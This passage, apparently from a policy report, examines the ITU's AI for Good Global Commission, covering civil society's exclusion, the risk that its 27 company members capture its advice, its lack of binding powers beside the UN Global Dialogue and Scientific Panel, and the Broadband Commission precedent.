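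Hickok and her co-authors are not neutral, because their organisations later signed the letter about the Commission, but the two accounts agree on the exclusion. Neither gives the organisers' reasons, which may have included security for the heads of state. Security would not explain why civil society discussions also had little effect on the summit's decisions, as Hickok and her colleagues judged. They call this a "participation paradox", in which organisers increasingly invite civil society to speak but seldom let it help set the agenda.

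Most of the Commission's members are the sort of people who were in the hall that day in New Delhi. If the ITU gave civil society more panels at its annual summit but no place on the Commission, it would repeat the Indian arrangement. Alanoca and Okolo report that almost half of the speakers at the 2025 summit came from technology companies. After the 2026 summit, Giulio Coppi of Access Now, a digital rights group that did not sign the letter, complained that participants had spent the week hearing the industry's idea of "good". Access Now planned a rival event called "Not AI for Good".

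The signatories praised the Global Dialogue for including civil society. Attendance was more than 4,200 according to EJIL: Talk!, or about 2,200 according to the Global Network Initiative. One signatory gave a keynote address during the governments' high-level segment, according to the Association for Progressive Communications' *Pushing for grounded and inclusive action at the WSIS Forum* (2026). But five civil society coalitions wrote in the Global Network Initiative's *Civil Society Read Out Report* (2026) that they had few opportunities to engage governments directly. They asked for fair representation among plenary speakers and at least two weeks' notice of changes to panels.

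Hickok and colleagues recommend "mingled tracks", in which governments, companies and civil society deliberate together. In Geneva on 8 July, the discussions were largely separate. While the commissioners held their first meeting at the summit, 180 other people spent the day discussing AI governance at the Palais des Nations, the UN's Geneva headquarters. Seventy of them came from civil society and 24 from universities, but only 17, or 9%, came from industry.

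### Whether these groups speak for the public

A defender of the Commission could question the critics' legitimacy, since nobody elected the Ada Lovelace Institute or the Committee to Protect Journalists. On this view, the government members already represent the public because elected ministers answer to voters, and including campaigners would only add another interest group.

The objection that civil society groups lack a public mandate would be stronger if the Commission required its other members to have one. Nobody elected the 27 company members either, and they have seats because of what they know and control. The signatories make a similar case for civil society, based on its expertise and ties to affected communities. The governments on the Commission also don't represent most of the world's voters, since 186 of the ITU's 194 member states have no national official on it.

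The lack of a mandate does make it hard to choose the members. The ITU could pick agreeable groups, and an open call would favour organisations that can afford to send people to Geneva. The candidates also disagree among themselves. In *Converging Concerns, Diverging Approaches* (2026), Jason Pielemeier, the director of the Global Network Initiative, compared four open letters on AI governance from 2026, not including the one to the ITU. He found that relatively few people had signed more than one and that each letter had different priorities. One or two commissioners could not speak for all of these people, so the ITU would need to publish how it chose them and whom they were meant to represent.

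Trade unions have a stronger claim to represent people than most groups, because their leaders answer to dues-paying members who can vote them out. Some international bodies reserve seats for labour, but no union signed the July letter.

Another possibility is to ask the public directly. At the Palais des Nations on 8 July, participants discussed a Citizens' Track, a plan to support hundreds of community assemblies where people would learn about AI and give their views. Formal links, which the organisers call "docking points", would carry those views into global meetings. The organisers are aiming for the next Global Dialogue and the Geneva AI summit, not the Commission, and were still discussing how to recruit participants and pay for the assemblies. If the plan works, civil society groups will have less reason to claim that they speak for the public, though they could still claim seats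 as experts, on the same terms as the companies.

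## The objection that companies will shape the rules meant for them

Adding a rights group or a trade union to the Commission would not satisfy everyone, because Nvidia, Amazon and Microsoft would keep their seats. Some critics fear that companies will use their place in UN bodies to influence how governments regulate AI, at the public's expense. Researchers call this regulatory capture when it happens to a regulator. Industry capture is a broader term that also covers bodies that only give advice, such as the Commission.

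### What counts as capture

The economist George Stigler made the best-known version of this argument in 1971, when he wrote that industries acquire regulation and that it is "designed and operated primarily for" their benefit. He did not use the phrase "regulatory capture" in that article, as Carrigan and Coglianese point out in *George J. Stigler, “The Theory of Economic Regulation”*. In the classic version, established firms welcome strict rules because newcomers cannot afford to comply with them. Later researchers added the opposite case, in which firms obtain weak rules or lax enforcement.

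Dal Bó (2006), in *Regulatory Capture*, reviewed models in which companies sway officials with information, pressure or the prospect of a job. His broad definition, which *Law Proofing the Future* (2026) quotes, covers any process by which "special interests affect state intervention in any of its forms". That is too wide to be much use here, because it includes a phone company persuading a ministry to correct a mistake in a draft rule, which may leave the public better off.

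Carpenter and Moss (2014), in *Preventing Regulatory Capture*, set a stricter test. They define capture as regulation that repeatedly turns away from the public interest and towards the industry's, "by the intent and action of the industry itself". Anyone alleging capture therefore has to say what the public interest required, specifically enough for others to dispute it. They must also show that policy moved towards what the industry wanted instead, and that the industry's own efforts plausibly caused a good part of the move, so it is not enough to show that a rule happens to make money for companies.

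Carpenter and Moss also think capture comes in degrees. Under weak capture, the public still gains from the regulation, though less than it should. Under strong capture, the public would be better off with no regulation, or with a completely new policy and agency.

The test needs some adjustment because the Commission makes no rules. Companies could still skew its advice, including by keeping it silent on a subject. The measure of the public interest also has to change. Carpenter suggested in ProMarket that, for a regulator, one can use the purposes lawmakers wrote into the statutes. The Commission has no statute, but it has published aims, such as strengthening trust in AI and closing gaps in infrastructure and skills. If it recommended something that raised cloud companies' sales and left Togo's government unable to change supplier, critics could compare the advice with those aims.

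Another difference is that the ITU invited executives onto the Commission to contribute their views, whereas Stigler's firms had to win over a regulator. A commissioner who argues for a company's position at a meeting is therefore doing nothing improper. Capture would mean that such positions repeatedly displaced the Commission's own aims in what it published. Since the commissioners meet once a year, a pattern could take several years to appear.

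Strong capture of an advisory body would mean advice so slanted that governments would do better without it. Weak capture, which is easier to imagine, might produce a sensible report on AI in hospitals that never mentions what happens when a supplier raises its prices.

### How influence works

In early 2024, Wei, then a researcher at RAND and Harvard, carried out the most detailed study of these channels in AI policy with Ezell and two other colleagues. For *How Do AI Companies “Fine-Tune” Policy?*, they held 17 interviews of 40 to 60 minutes each, mostly with academics and staff of think tanks and advocacy groups, but also with one current and one former congressional staffer. They contacted nobody who was working for a developer of general-purpose AI. They showed the experts a table of ways industry can influence policy and asked which mattered most in the United States.

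| Channel | Interviews naming it, out of 17 |
|---|---|
| Agenda-setting | 15 |
| Advocacy, such as lobbying and private meetings | 13 |
| Influence through academic research | 10 |
| Withholding or selecting information | 9 |
| Status of executives and technical experts | 7 |
| Influence through the media | 7 |

These counts are of how many experts thought a channel was important, not how often it changed a policy. Most interviewees did not believe that industry had captured US policy on general-purpose AI, although many disliked how much influence it had. The experts also had few outcomes to judge, because authorities in the United States, Britain and the European Union were not yet enforcing any rules for general-purpose AI.

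#### Agenda-setting

Whoever proposes the topics for a meeting can influence its outcome before anyone disagrees. The members discuss those topics, and the staff write a paper about them. If the proposal leaves out the price of cloud services, nobody drafts a recommendation on prices, so no member has to argue against one.

Companies can also shape how officials understand the topics that are on the agenda. A policy expert at a British think tank told Wei and colleagues that firms hold workshops to influence which AI harms are seen as important. The former congressional staffer said companies steer debates into technical detail, and compared this to arguing with the military about its own statistics.

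Benioff, who co-chairs the Commission and runs a software company, told Axios what the first meeting would cover. He listed infrastructure first and trust and safety last. The order may mean nothing, but an executive was in a position to announce the agenda, and the other company members did not need to lobby anyone to get a hearing.

#### Control of information

Suppose a minister on the Commission asks how often chatbots give dangerous medical advice. The developers hold the usage records. A company could decline to share them and offer a successful hospital pilot instead, and the Commission might cite the pilot because it had no other evidence. Experts interviewed by Wei and colleagues described companies both withholding information and sharing selected good news. One pointed out that OpenAI had disclosed less about GPT-4 than about its earlier models.

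Companies do not seem to use public comments to flood US agencies with more technical material than officials can check, which is another way they could influence the rules. In *Honest Brokers in AI Regulation*, Tran, Gueorguieva and colleagues (2026) used language models to extract the sources cited in 2,664 comments on 40 federal proposals and requests for information about AI. In comments of equal length, businesses supplied less evidence than other groups, while universities, governments and civil society cited more research and law. Tran and colleagues found little support for the idea that public comments alone let companies capture regulators through information.

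This is reassuring about flooding but does little to address concerns about secrecy, since a comment contains only what a company chose to disclose. Anyone may also comment on a US proposal, so Microsoft's critics can file on the same docket as Microsoft, whereas the Commission has no such procedure.

#### Status and social ties

Tech executives can influence officials through status, without favours or threats. Officials give extra weight to the views of people who have built something famous, and some enjoy spending time with them. An employee of an EU think tank told Wei and colleagues that elected politicians seek proximity to "the cool tech CEO". An expert at a technical research organisation described the claim that only "builders" really understand AI, which companies can use to dismiss outside experts who worry about its risks.

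Friendships also help executives influence policy. A think-tank economist said that one executive's many personal relationships were a key reason for that person's voice in policy debates. Yearly meetings in Geneva could create more such ties. A minister who hopes Amazon will build a data centre in their country may hesitate to contradict its chief executive in front of three presidents.

#### Funding

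An organisation that depends on a company's money may avoid offending it without being asked. It might drop a critical speaker from a panel or soften a sentence in a report because next year's budget is uncertain. For this reason, *Big AI's Regulatory Capture* (Birhane, Angius and colleagues, 2026) lists corporate sponsorship of events as a mechanism of capture.

Corporate supporters of the 2025 AI for Good summit included Team Extension, Swisslog and KUKA, according to the ITU. None of the three has a commissioner, so their support suggests little about the Commission. It would be more concerning if Nvidia or Salesforce funded the Commission's secretariat, but the Commission's main public documents do not list the secretariat's funders.

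#### Forum-shifting

A company that expects a strict decision from one body can try to move the question to a more lenient one. It might tell a parliament that AI crosses borders and that an international group is already working on it. If the parliament waits and the group issues voluntary principles, the company can then cite those principles as a reason the country needs no law. The Commission could serve as that group, although so far this is only a possibility.

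The Commission could also recommend leaving some questions to technical standards. Tomas Lamanauskas, the ITU's deputy secretary-general, said at the summit that binding global frameworks were essentially unachievable in the current political climate, Stokel-Walker reports. Bilel Jamoussi, a senior official in the agency's standards bureau, called standards the most practical entry point for cooperation. Leaving a question to standards would move it to committees that few voters follow and where companies do much of the work.

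American companies might not be comfortable at the ITU. Chinese institutions lead several of its new AI efforts, including one on evaluating models. Arnaud Taddei, a strategist at the US chip company Broadcom who chairs an ITU standards group, complained that Western executives no longer know what the ITU is.

### A newer map of companies' influence

Birhane and colleagues have made the broadest attempt so far to catalogue how AI companies influence policy. They identified 27 mechanisms, from lobbying and bribery to hype, and found 249 instances of them in 100 news articles. The most common justification, that regulation stifles innovation, appeared in 16 of the articles.

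The count depends heavily on which articles the researchers read. They drew 25 from a collection that experts had assembled on regulation and capture. The other 75 were Reuters reports from around the AI summits in Britain, South Korea and France. Lobbying appeared in 40% of the first group and 3% of the second. The mechanisms were also hard to recognise. Two people read each article, and before discussing their disagreements, they had chosen exactly the same labels for only 21 of the 100 articles and had no label in common for 35.

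Birhane and colleagues say they did not try to measure the extent of capture. Many of their 249 instances would fail the test that Carpenter and Moss set, because a company that exaggerates its product or breaks a privacy law has not changed a policy by doing so. The catalogue is more useful as a list of things to watch for. One entry, governments repeating the industry's framing while neglecting other views, seems especially relevant to the commission, where members from business outnumber those from government by more than three to one.

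### The Commission's topics and its members' business

Several of the Commission's subjects directly concern what its members sell. The table matches three of these subjects to the companies with the most at stake and gives invented examples of advice.

| Subject | Members with most at stake | A captured recommendation | An uncaptured recommendation |
|---|---|---|---|
| How concentration of computing power affects AI | Nvidia and Qualcomm (chips); Amazon, Google and Microsoft (cloud services) | Governments should buy more capacity from today's suppliers, who will give universities free credits. | Competition authorities should examine chip and cloud markets, and public buyers should insist on being able to switch supplier. |
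| The "appropriate level and sources of intervention" | Amazon, Anthropic, Cohere, Google, Microsoft and Sakana AI (AI models) | Developers should write their own safety rules, and governments should wait for proof of serious harm. | Independent experts should test the riskiest systems, and a public authority should have the power to act on the results. |
| Access to infrastructure | Bharti, MTN, Orange, Reliance, Vodafone, ZTE and the GSMA (networks); the cloud companies | Governments should subsidise networks and data centres without conditions. | Governments should award subsidies by open tender, with published prices and targets for poor and remote areas. |

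Computing power is already concentrated. The United States has about three-quarters of the capacity behind the leading AI supercomputers and China has roughly 15%, according to the UN's Scientific Panel (The Next Web, *UN's first global AI science panel warns the window to govern the*, 2026). Free credits would help a university in Windhoek that cannot afford to train a model, but they would also get its researchers used to one company's system and would not change who owns the computers.

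A Commission text that companies had not captured would resemble the Ada Lovelace Institute's advice to governments on public computing. The institute recommends protecting government strategies from industry lobbying and considering separate measures against market concentration. Readers can compare the Commission's eventual text with this advice, though the institute has its own view about company influence, having signed the open letter to the ITU.

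Company influence is harder to detect in advice about intervention, because light regulation is sometimes right. Wei and colleagues accept that self-regulation can be beneficial, and a Commission with no company members might recommend it for a translation app. Company influence could also produce strict advice. A licence that cost 50 million dollars might suit Google and exclude a start-up, which is the danger Stigler described. Readers of the Commission's advice would therefore have to ask who would bear a proposal's costs and who would avoid them, as well as how strict it is.

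Companies and the public often want the same thing on access. A new mast benefits both a village without a signal and the operator that builds it. The conditions attached to public money matter more than the decision to spend it. ECFR's *Reducing global imbalances in AI* (2026) proposes common procurement guidelines for the G7 countries, which would pool their buying power and make them less dependent on a few suppliers. It proposes setting the guidelines at a level that developing economies can meet. Similar guidelines from the Commission would partly answer Josephine Teo's request for help with the terms on which countries buy AI.

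A recommendation that matched the captured column would not prove capture. If the ITU's staff drafted a sentence about switching suppliers, a cloud company's commissioner asked them to delete it, and the published text lacked it, that would be good evidence of capture, particularly if it happened again the next year. But if nobody had drafted the sentence, an outsider could not tell whether it was missing because of the company's influence, a shortage of time or the ministers' indifference.

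### The critics

Giulio Coppi's complaint about the industry's idea of "good" is about who defines the goal. He contrasted the summit with the Global Dialogue, where speakers had warned about AI's humanitarian risks. If "good" means that more people use AI, a company can do good by selling more of it, even if no one has checked whether people in a refugee camp want a chatbot. Coppi was describing the summit as a whole, not the Commission's meeting, but the Commission uses the summit's name and vocabulary.

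In *UN Scientific Panel Warns of AI Concentration, But UN’s Vision Entrenches It* (2026), Bradley McNeil, a doctoral researcher at McMaster University in Canada, makes a related criticism of the UN's wider plans for AI. He argues that the UN warns about concentration while promoting a rapid spread of AI that depends on private investment. He observes that a country can have its own firms build its data centres and still rely on Nvidia's chips and on cloud services from Microsoft and Amazon. All three companies have a commissioner. McNeil also worries about a proposed Global AI Fund, because companies might contribute computing power and training that tie the recipients to them.

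McNeil's argument holds even if no executive behaves badly. UN officials may want AI to spread for reasons such as better health care, and arrive at a policy that suits Nvidia without any pressure from the company. That would not be capture under Carpenter and Moss's definition, because the industry did not cause it. But the countries concerned would be just as dependent, and removing the executives from the Commission would not help them.

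Birhane and colleagues take a stricter position, borrowed from campaigns against the tobacco, drug and oil industries. They want governments to separate public from private interests and adopt binding rules for officials' dealings with companies. Their paper came out before the ITU launched the Commission and does not discuss it, but a strict separation would leave little room for executives on any UN body that advises on their industry. The comparison with tobacco is imperfect because a health agency wants people to stop buying cigarettes, whereas the ITU wants more people to benefit from AI. The ITU therefore has reasons to work with the sellers that a health agency lacks.

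The ITU had heard such worries before it chose the commissioners. The ITU's *Annual AI Governance Report 2025* (2025) records a remark by George Papandreou, a former prime minister of Greece, that powerful corporations increasingly influence politics. Some panellists feared that those already in power would collect AI's benefits while the wider public bore the risks. After the commission's launch, the partisan Spanish site Insurgente reported in *La Comisión para la IA de la ONU nace con amplia mayoría* (2026) that various organisations, which it did not name, feared big technology companies would control future regulation.

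### The replies

Defenders of the Commission can answer that the companies' competing interests guard against capture. Nvidia earns more when chips are expensive, while Cohere and Sakana AI have to pay for computing power. Amazon and Google buy Nvidia's chips but also compete with it by designing some of their own. Anthropic and Adecco might disagree about which of them should be liable if a hiring system discriminated against older applicants. Because the Commission has 27 business members, a proposal that favoured one would usually harm another.

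This protection is weaker when most companies agree, for example that any new legal duties should be light. Differences among members can even make their agreement more persuasive. The expert who described the claim about "builders" also told Wei and colleagues that industry consensus was "by far the biggest channel of influence", because governments often defer to it. A joint statement by Nvidia, Pfizer and FedEx would look like a broad consensus, although no consumer group had helped write it.

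A related reply is that technology companies seldom seek the kind of regulation Stigler described. *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025) calls the industry "remarkably unlikely to lobby for regulatory moats" against competitors. It adds that many other groups threatened by AI, including lawyers, media companies and universities, could also try to sway a regulator. Both points are fair, but neither addresses the main worry about AI, which is that industry will obtain weak rules or none. Most of the experts in the 2024 interviews feared this outcome, and only three discussed companies using rules against competitors.

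Defenders can also say that a conflict of interest does not prove influence. Carpenter and Moss discuss an 1892 letter in which Richard Olney, a corporate lawyer who soon became US attorney general, advised a railroad president against seeking repeal of the Interstate Commerce Act. Olney wrote that the commission supervising the railroads satisfied the public while its supervision was "almost entirely nominal", and he expected it to favour the railroads more as it aged. Scholars have quoted the letter ever since as evidence of capture, but Carpenter and Moss point out that it shows only what one interested observer predicted.

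The fears about the Commission are predictions too. Its first meeting produced a general call for urgent action, which is too vague to favour any company. It would be wrong to describe the Commission as captured because of its membership list alone. But Carpenter and Moss acknowledge that the strict standard, which requires proof of intent, may cause researchers to miss real cases. Intent would be especially hard to prove if the influence consisted of a few private conversations in Geneva.

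The last reply is that companies can lobby governments without any commission, and already do so on a large scale. Wei and colleagues cite estimates that in 2023 industry hired 85% of the Washington lobbyists working on AI and accounted for 77% of the registered meetings on AI held by senior members of the European Commission. A company that wanted weaker American rules would gain little from a yearly meeting of a group in which the US government has no seat.

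Through the Commission, companies could publish their positions under the name of a UN agency and beside the names of three presidents, which a lobbyist cannot do. Governments with few AI experts of their own might take such a text for neutral advice, so the Commission could give companies more influence in Togo or Namibia than in the United States. Membership also carries some risk for the companies. According to Wei and colleagues, many firms that support AI regulation in public are much less supportive in private. If an executive signed a call for independent testing and the company's lobbyists then opposed such testing at home, critics could quote the call the executive had signed.

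## The view that the Commission will matter little

Sceptics doubt that the Commission's advice will carry the weight that the fear of capture assumes. They point out that the Commission has no powers, that its members want different things, that the UN already has two other bodies for AI, and that legislatures make the binding rules. On this view, it hardly matters who the members are. Nobody seems to have made the whole case in one place, but journalists and diplomats made parts of it in July 2026.

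### Disagreement and the lack of powers

Axios described governments as "miles apart" on how to regulate AI and expected the group to struggle to agree on concrete goals. Even if the commissioners agreed, they would return to countries with different laws and companies with different products. Many governments also want digital sovereignty, meaning more control over the technology they depend on, much of which they buy from foreign companies on the Commission.

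People disagree about priorities as well as rules. In the consultations for the Global Dialogue, governments ranked capacity-building (help with skills, computing power and institutions) first. Nearly every other group ranked safety first, according to Brookings' *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* (2026), a briefing from a Washington think tank. The Commission's focus areas include both subjects, so it can write about each without choosing which should come first.

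Advisory bodies can matter without powers, however. The Scientific Panel exists because an earlier advisory group recommended it, as Minkara recounts on the website of the UN Information Center in Washington. That group, which included people from Microsoft and Sony, could not bind anyone either. But while it worked, governments were negotiating the Global Digital Compact, a UN agreement on digital technology, and they could write its proposal into the text. The Commission has similar opportunities. States set the ITU's priorities for AI in Doha in November 2026, and in 2027 they are due to negotiate shared priorities for AI governance through the Global Dialogue. The Commission apparently published no proposal in time for Doha, but it could still prepare one for the Dialogue.

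### The Global Dialogue and the Scientific Panel

UN member states decided to create both bodies in the Global Digital Compact of September 2024. The UN General Assembly's *Terms of reference and modalities for the establishment and functioning* (2025), or resolution 79/325, sets their rules and covers only non-military AI. The Assembly adopted it without a vote on 26 August 2025.

The Panel summarises existing research on the opportunities, risks and effects of AI. It produces one report a year and can add shorter thematic briefs. The report should be useful to policymakers but must not prescribe policy. The Panel's 40 members serve for three years in a personal capacity. Under the resolution, the Secretary-General recommends candidates after an open call, and the Assembly appoints the members. No more than two members may share a nationality or an affiliation, none may work for the UN,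 and all must disclose conflicts of interest.

The United States asked for a recorded vote in February 2026 on the list of members for the United Nations' artificial intelligence panel. It lost 117 to 2, with only Paraguay on its side and two abstentions, according to the United Nations' *General Assembly Appoints Artificial Intelligence Panel, Names Joint Inspection Unit Members* (2026). No assembly of states voted on the list of commissioners.

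The Dialogue is a yearly meeting of up to two days, alternating between Geneva and New York. It is open to all UN member states and to companies, researchers and civil society, and governments also have their own high-level segment. The first Dialogue drew delegations from 163 countries and more than 60 ministers, according to CADE's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance Co-Chairs’ Summary finally published*. The European Union's statement for its 27 members, *Global Dialogue on Artificial Intelligence Governance* (2026), called it the first dedicated meeting of all UN members on governing AI.

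Two co-chairs, one from a developed and one from a developing country, write a summary of each Dialogue. The 2026 co-chairs, the UN ambassadors of Estonia and El Salvador, found four areas of "emerging convergence", according to the UN Innovation Network's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance*. One is that AI holds promise for development if countries build capacity rather than just gain access to the technology. Another is that gaps in infrastructure, computing power and skills still determine which countries can develop and govern AI. The co-chairs' summary is more detailed than the Commission's call for urgent action, but it is no more binding.

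The second Dialogue, in New York on 3 and 4 May 2027, has a harder task. Its co-chairs must consult governments and seek "common understandings" on the priorities for international AI governance. These will inform a review of the Global Digital Compact during the Assembly session that opens in September 2027. The Assembly may then decide whether the Dialogue and the Panel continue.

| | Global Dialogue | Scientific Panel | The Commission |
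|---|---|---|---|
| Mandate | General Assembly resolution 79/325 | General Assembly resolution 79/325 | An ITU initiative; its founding document cites no Assembly resolution |
| Who takes part | All UN member states, with companies, researchers and civil society | 40 experts whom the Assembly appointed | 44 founding members, 27 of them from companies |
| Output | Co-chairs' summary each year; common understandings in 2027 | Annual report on the evidence, without policy prescriptions | Calls to action, coupled with initiatives |
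| Can it bind anyone? | No | No | No |

Only the Dialogue and the Panel have authority from the General Assembly. In July, the ITU described the Dialogue as "mandated by the UN General Assembly" but named no such source for the Commission. The ITU does have general mandates from its own member states to work on AI, and it can set up advisory groups. But the Commission is a group of invited individuals, so a minister can ignore it more easily than the Dialogue or the Panel, which exist because states asked for them. The Commission also has to find its own audience, while the Panel's co-chairs can brief the Assembly up to twice a year.

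The charge of duplication is partly fair. The resolution gives the Dialogue seven topics, including trustworthy AI, gaps in capacity, and AI's social and economic effects, and most of the Commission's agenda would fit under them. But the Panel assesses evidence and the Dialogue lets governments compare positions, and neither has the job of collecting pledges from companies. Obtaining specific pledges would set the Commission apart from both, but if it issues only general statements, the sceptics will be right that the UN did not need a third body for that.

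### Why a binding global framework is unlikely

Tomas Lamanauskas, the ITU's deputy secretary-general, accepts part of the sceptics' case, since he considers binding global frameworks essentially unachievable in the current political climate. He told the summit that this leaves "national frameworks applied globally" and company policies that reach users wherever they live, Stokel-Walker reports. A developer that changes a chatbot to satisfy the EU, for example, may release the same version in Namibia, whose parliament had no say in the rule. Annalena Baerbock, then president of the General Assembly, told the same summit that agreement among the UN's 193 members was "almost impossible".

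The United States opposes such a framework. "We totally reject global governance of AI," Michael Kratsios, the White House technology adviser, said in New Delhi in February 2026, as quoted in AFP's *US 'totally' rejects global AI governance* (2026). The White House's *U.S. Promotes AI Adoption, Sovereignty, and Exports at India AI Impact Summit* (2026) presented this as pursuing "real AI sovereignty". The same month, an American diplomat at the General Assembly called the Panel and the Dialogue a "significant overreach of the UN's mandate and competence".

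The United States prefers to cooperate with countries it chooses. In June 2026, 34 nations joined it in signing a statement supporting a pro-growth approach to AI. Brookings reports that Pax Silica, a US-led group that aims to secure supply chains for chips and AI, grew to 24 signatories that month. The new signatories included Kazakhstan, whose AI minister is a commissioner, so a government can work with both the United States and the ITU.

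China supports a central role for the UN. CSIS's *What the UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance Reveals* reports that when the UN launched the Dialogue in September 2025, China strongly backed a global framework and only the United States pushed back. At the first full session in July 2026, the Chinese ambassador in Geneva, Jia Guide, called for upholding the UN as "the main channel", according to the Chinese foreign ministry's *Delivers Remarks on “Bridging AI Divides” at the Inaugural UN Global Dialogue* (2026).

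Nevertheless, 29 countries signed an agreement later in July to establish a separate body proposed by China, the World AI Cooperation Organization, which will probably be based in Shanghai. Speakers at a Brookings meeting noted that no Western countries and few African ones took part, and they saw the event as more about appearances than clear commitments.

China's support for shared rules also has limits. In February 2026, China and the United States both declined to sign a non-binding declaration on military AI at a summit in Spain, according to Capacity's *US and China snub military AI agreement at global summit* (2026). Military AI is unusually sensitive, but the episode suggests that great powers may refuse to sign even non-binding texts.

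Neither government has a seat on the Commission, so neither can veto its statements. But anything the commissioners agree on will also lack the backing of the two states with the most direct control over leading AI developers.

### Technical standards

With treaties out of reach, some officials expect technical standards to partly take their place. A standard is an agreed specification, such as how to test a model or how an AI agent should prove its identity. The ITU calls its standards "recommendations", and companies are free to ignore them. They gain force when a law refers to them, a ministry writes them into a contract, or customers and lenders expect them. Philippe Metzger, who heads another standards organisation, the International Electrotechnical Commission, told Stokel-Walker that standards give a company credibility and access to markets, and make it "more bankable".

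The ITU has published or is developing more than 470 AI standards and related publications. Many cover narrow technical matters, such as running a mobile network or compressing images, but others come closer to governance. In March 2025, the agency adopted a recommendation on benchmarking foundation models, the large general-purpose systems on which developers build chatbots and other products. The recommendation's backers are now turning it into a testing system they hope the whole world will use.

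The choice of test can affect what people accept as safe. Suppose a benchmark measured whether a chatbot insults its users but not whether it helps them make poison. A dangerous model could pass, and a government that relied on the result would have accepted the benchmark writers' idea of safety, perhaps without noticing.

China has put a lot of effort into this work. The state-backed China Academy of Information and Communications Technology leads the evaluation project. A new ITU group on embodied AI (robots and other machines that act in the physical world) has Chinese leaders and will next meet in Hangzhou. Huawei and China Mobile support another group, on verifying the identity of AI agents, though so do the French company Thales and the French and South Korean governments. "They have planned it, they have organized themselves," said Arnaud Taddei, the Broadcom strategist, about his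 Chinese colleagues.

The US administration does not want international bodies to write global AI standards that rivals such as China and Russia can shape, according to Nextgov's *US opposes global AI standards but sees value coordinating on ‘real-world harms’* (2026). If American developers and regulators ignore the ITU's benchmark, it could still influence purchasing in Asia and Africa, but it would not be a global rule in practice.

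Stokel-Walker argues that governance is really made in standards bodies when treaties are not an option. This is truer of some standards bodies than others. Two European organisations, CEN and CENELEC, are writing the standards that support the EU's AI Act, and they recently approved the first. Once the EU formally recognises such a standard, a company that follows it is presumed to meet the legal duties it covers. The ITU's benchmark is not backed by a comparable law.

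The Commission has no formal role in setting ITU standards, even where those standards matter. Technical study groups draft them and ITU members approve them. A company that wanted to influence how governments test AI would do better to send engineers to a study group than to send its chief executive to the Commission.

### Where companies face duties and deadlines

The EU and several US states already impose legal duties on AI developers. The Next Web reported in August 2026 that the European Commission had gained the power on 2 August to evaluate general-purpose models, restrict their access to the EU market, and fine their providers up to 3% of worldwide turnover or 15 million euros, whichever is higher. Reuters, citing Bloomberg, reported in December that the European Commission planned to open formal investigations of Anthropic and OpenAI. Jack Clark's seat on the AI for Good Global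 Commission does not protect Anthropic from such an investigation.

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large developers to publish safety frameworks and report serious incidents within 15 days. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, requires such reports within 72 hours and sets fines of up to 1 million dollars for a first violation, according to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026). Illinois will be the first state to require annual independent audits, starting in 2028, according to *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026) by the law firm Morrison Foerster.

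The White House has relied on voluntary commitments. Companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence (the administration's name for all AI) with President Trump on 29 September 2026. In December, the White House said that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX had agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by the end of the month. Minimum standards for their internal controls are due by 31 January 2027, according to *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (Reuters, 2026).

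The accord is awkward for the sceptics because it is no more binding than a call to action. However, it names the companies, what they must do and by when. If Nvidia has no auditor in January, a journalist can ask why. The companies also made their promises to a government that can regulate them and is a large customer. The commissioners' call for urgent action has no dates, and even if it did, Rwanda or Togo could put far less pressure on Nvidia. Still, Anthropic, Google and Nvidia each have a commissioner and have shown that they will accept a deadline, so the Commission could at least ask them for one.

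The sceptics' case is strong where AI Trust touches on regulation. Other institutions already make and enforce the rules, and Estonia, as an EU member, is the only state on the Commission that had a vote on any of them. Their case is weaker for AI Access. A country short of computing power mostly needs investment, and an advisory body might help to arrange some without legal authority. However, a quarter of the world's people remained offline after 15 years of the Broadband Commission's advocacy.

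### The worry that the Commission will crowd out other forums

Even if the sceptics are right and the Commission changes no policy, it could do harm by drawing attention and legitimacy away from forums where every state has a voice. Three presidents and the head of Nvidia are more newsworthy than a co-chairs' summary. The states without a seat would lose most, since the Global Dialogue on AI Governance is where they can speak as equals. Its co-chair from El Salvador said that many had been "eager to finally have a say", according to the United Nations transcript *Opening of the Global Dialogue on AI Governance*.

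The schedule makes some competition between the Dialogue and the Commission likely. In 2026 a minister could attend both on one trip to Geneva. In 2027 the Dialogue will be in New York in May and the Commission in Geneva in June, so a small ministry, like a small civil society group, will face a choice between them.

Staff time is limited too. The ITU supports the Commission and also shares the secretariat of the Dialogue and the Panel with UNESCO and the UN technology envoy's office. The General Assembly asked for support for the Dialogue and the Panel "within existing resources", and the ITU has told its Council that it needs more money for its AI work. Officials who draft papers for the commissioners in March will have less time to prepare for the New York meeting.

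The Commission's effect on the Dialogue's legitimacy is harder to track. A company that disliked a proposal in the Dialogue could cite a milder statement from the Commission as the UN's view, and many readers would not know that the General Assembly had no role in it. A government that wanted to end the Dialogue in the coming review could argue that the UN had another place to discuss AI.

So far there is little sign of any of this. In its closing press release for the week, the ITU described the Dialogue before it described the Commission, and said the Dialogue had given every country a voice. IISD, which covers UN negotiations, gave the Commission one sentence and reported more about the Dialogue, including the four priorities Secretary-General Guterres set out there: safety, red lines, capacity and transparency. Estonia helped chair the Dialogue while its president joined the Commission,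 so at least one government did not treat them as alternatives.

The second Dialogue will offer a better test. Its attendance can be compared with the 163 delegations and 60 ministers of 2026, although a fall in the number of ministers would prove little by itself, since most states have an ambassador in New York who could attend instead. It would be stronger evidence if ministers and executives skipped the Dialogue in May and then attended the Commission in Geneva in June. The evidence would be stronger still if a government or company cited the Commission as a reason to drop a subject from the common understandings, or if the ITU moved staff from the Dialogue to the Commission.

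The Commission could also strengthen the Dialogue. The co-chairs must take account of contributions from stakeholders when they draft the common understandings, so the commissioners could send them a written contribution before May. The resolution encourages companies to help pay for people from developing countries to attend, provided that the funding is public. If Amazon or Microsoft did so at the Commission's request, more of those countries could speak there.

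## Does a commission without powers change anything? The Broadband Commission, 2010 to 2025

Supporters of the Commission think leaders can advance a goal by publicly agreeing on it. Sceptics expect a yearly meeting, a few reports and little else. The Commission is too new to show who is right, but its model, the Broadband Commission for Sustainable Development, had no powers either and lasted fifteen years. Paul Kagame co-chaired that body throughout with Carlos Slim, the Mexican telecoms billionaire. The AI commission repeated this pairing of a head of state with an executive when Kagame and Marc Benioff became its co-chairs in 2026.

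### Members, money and working method

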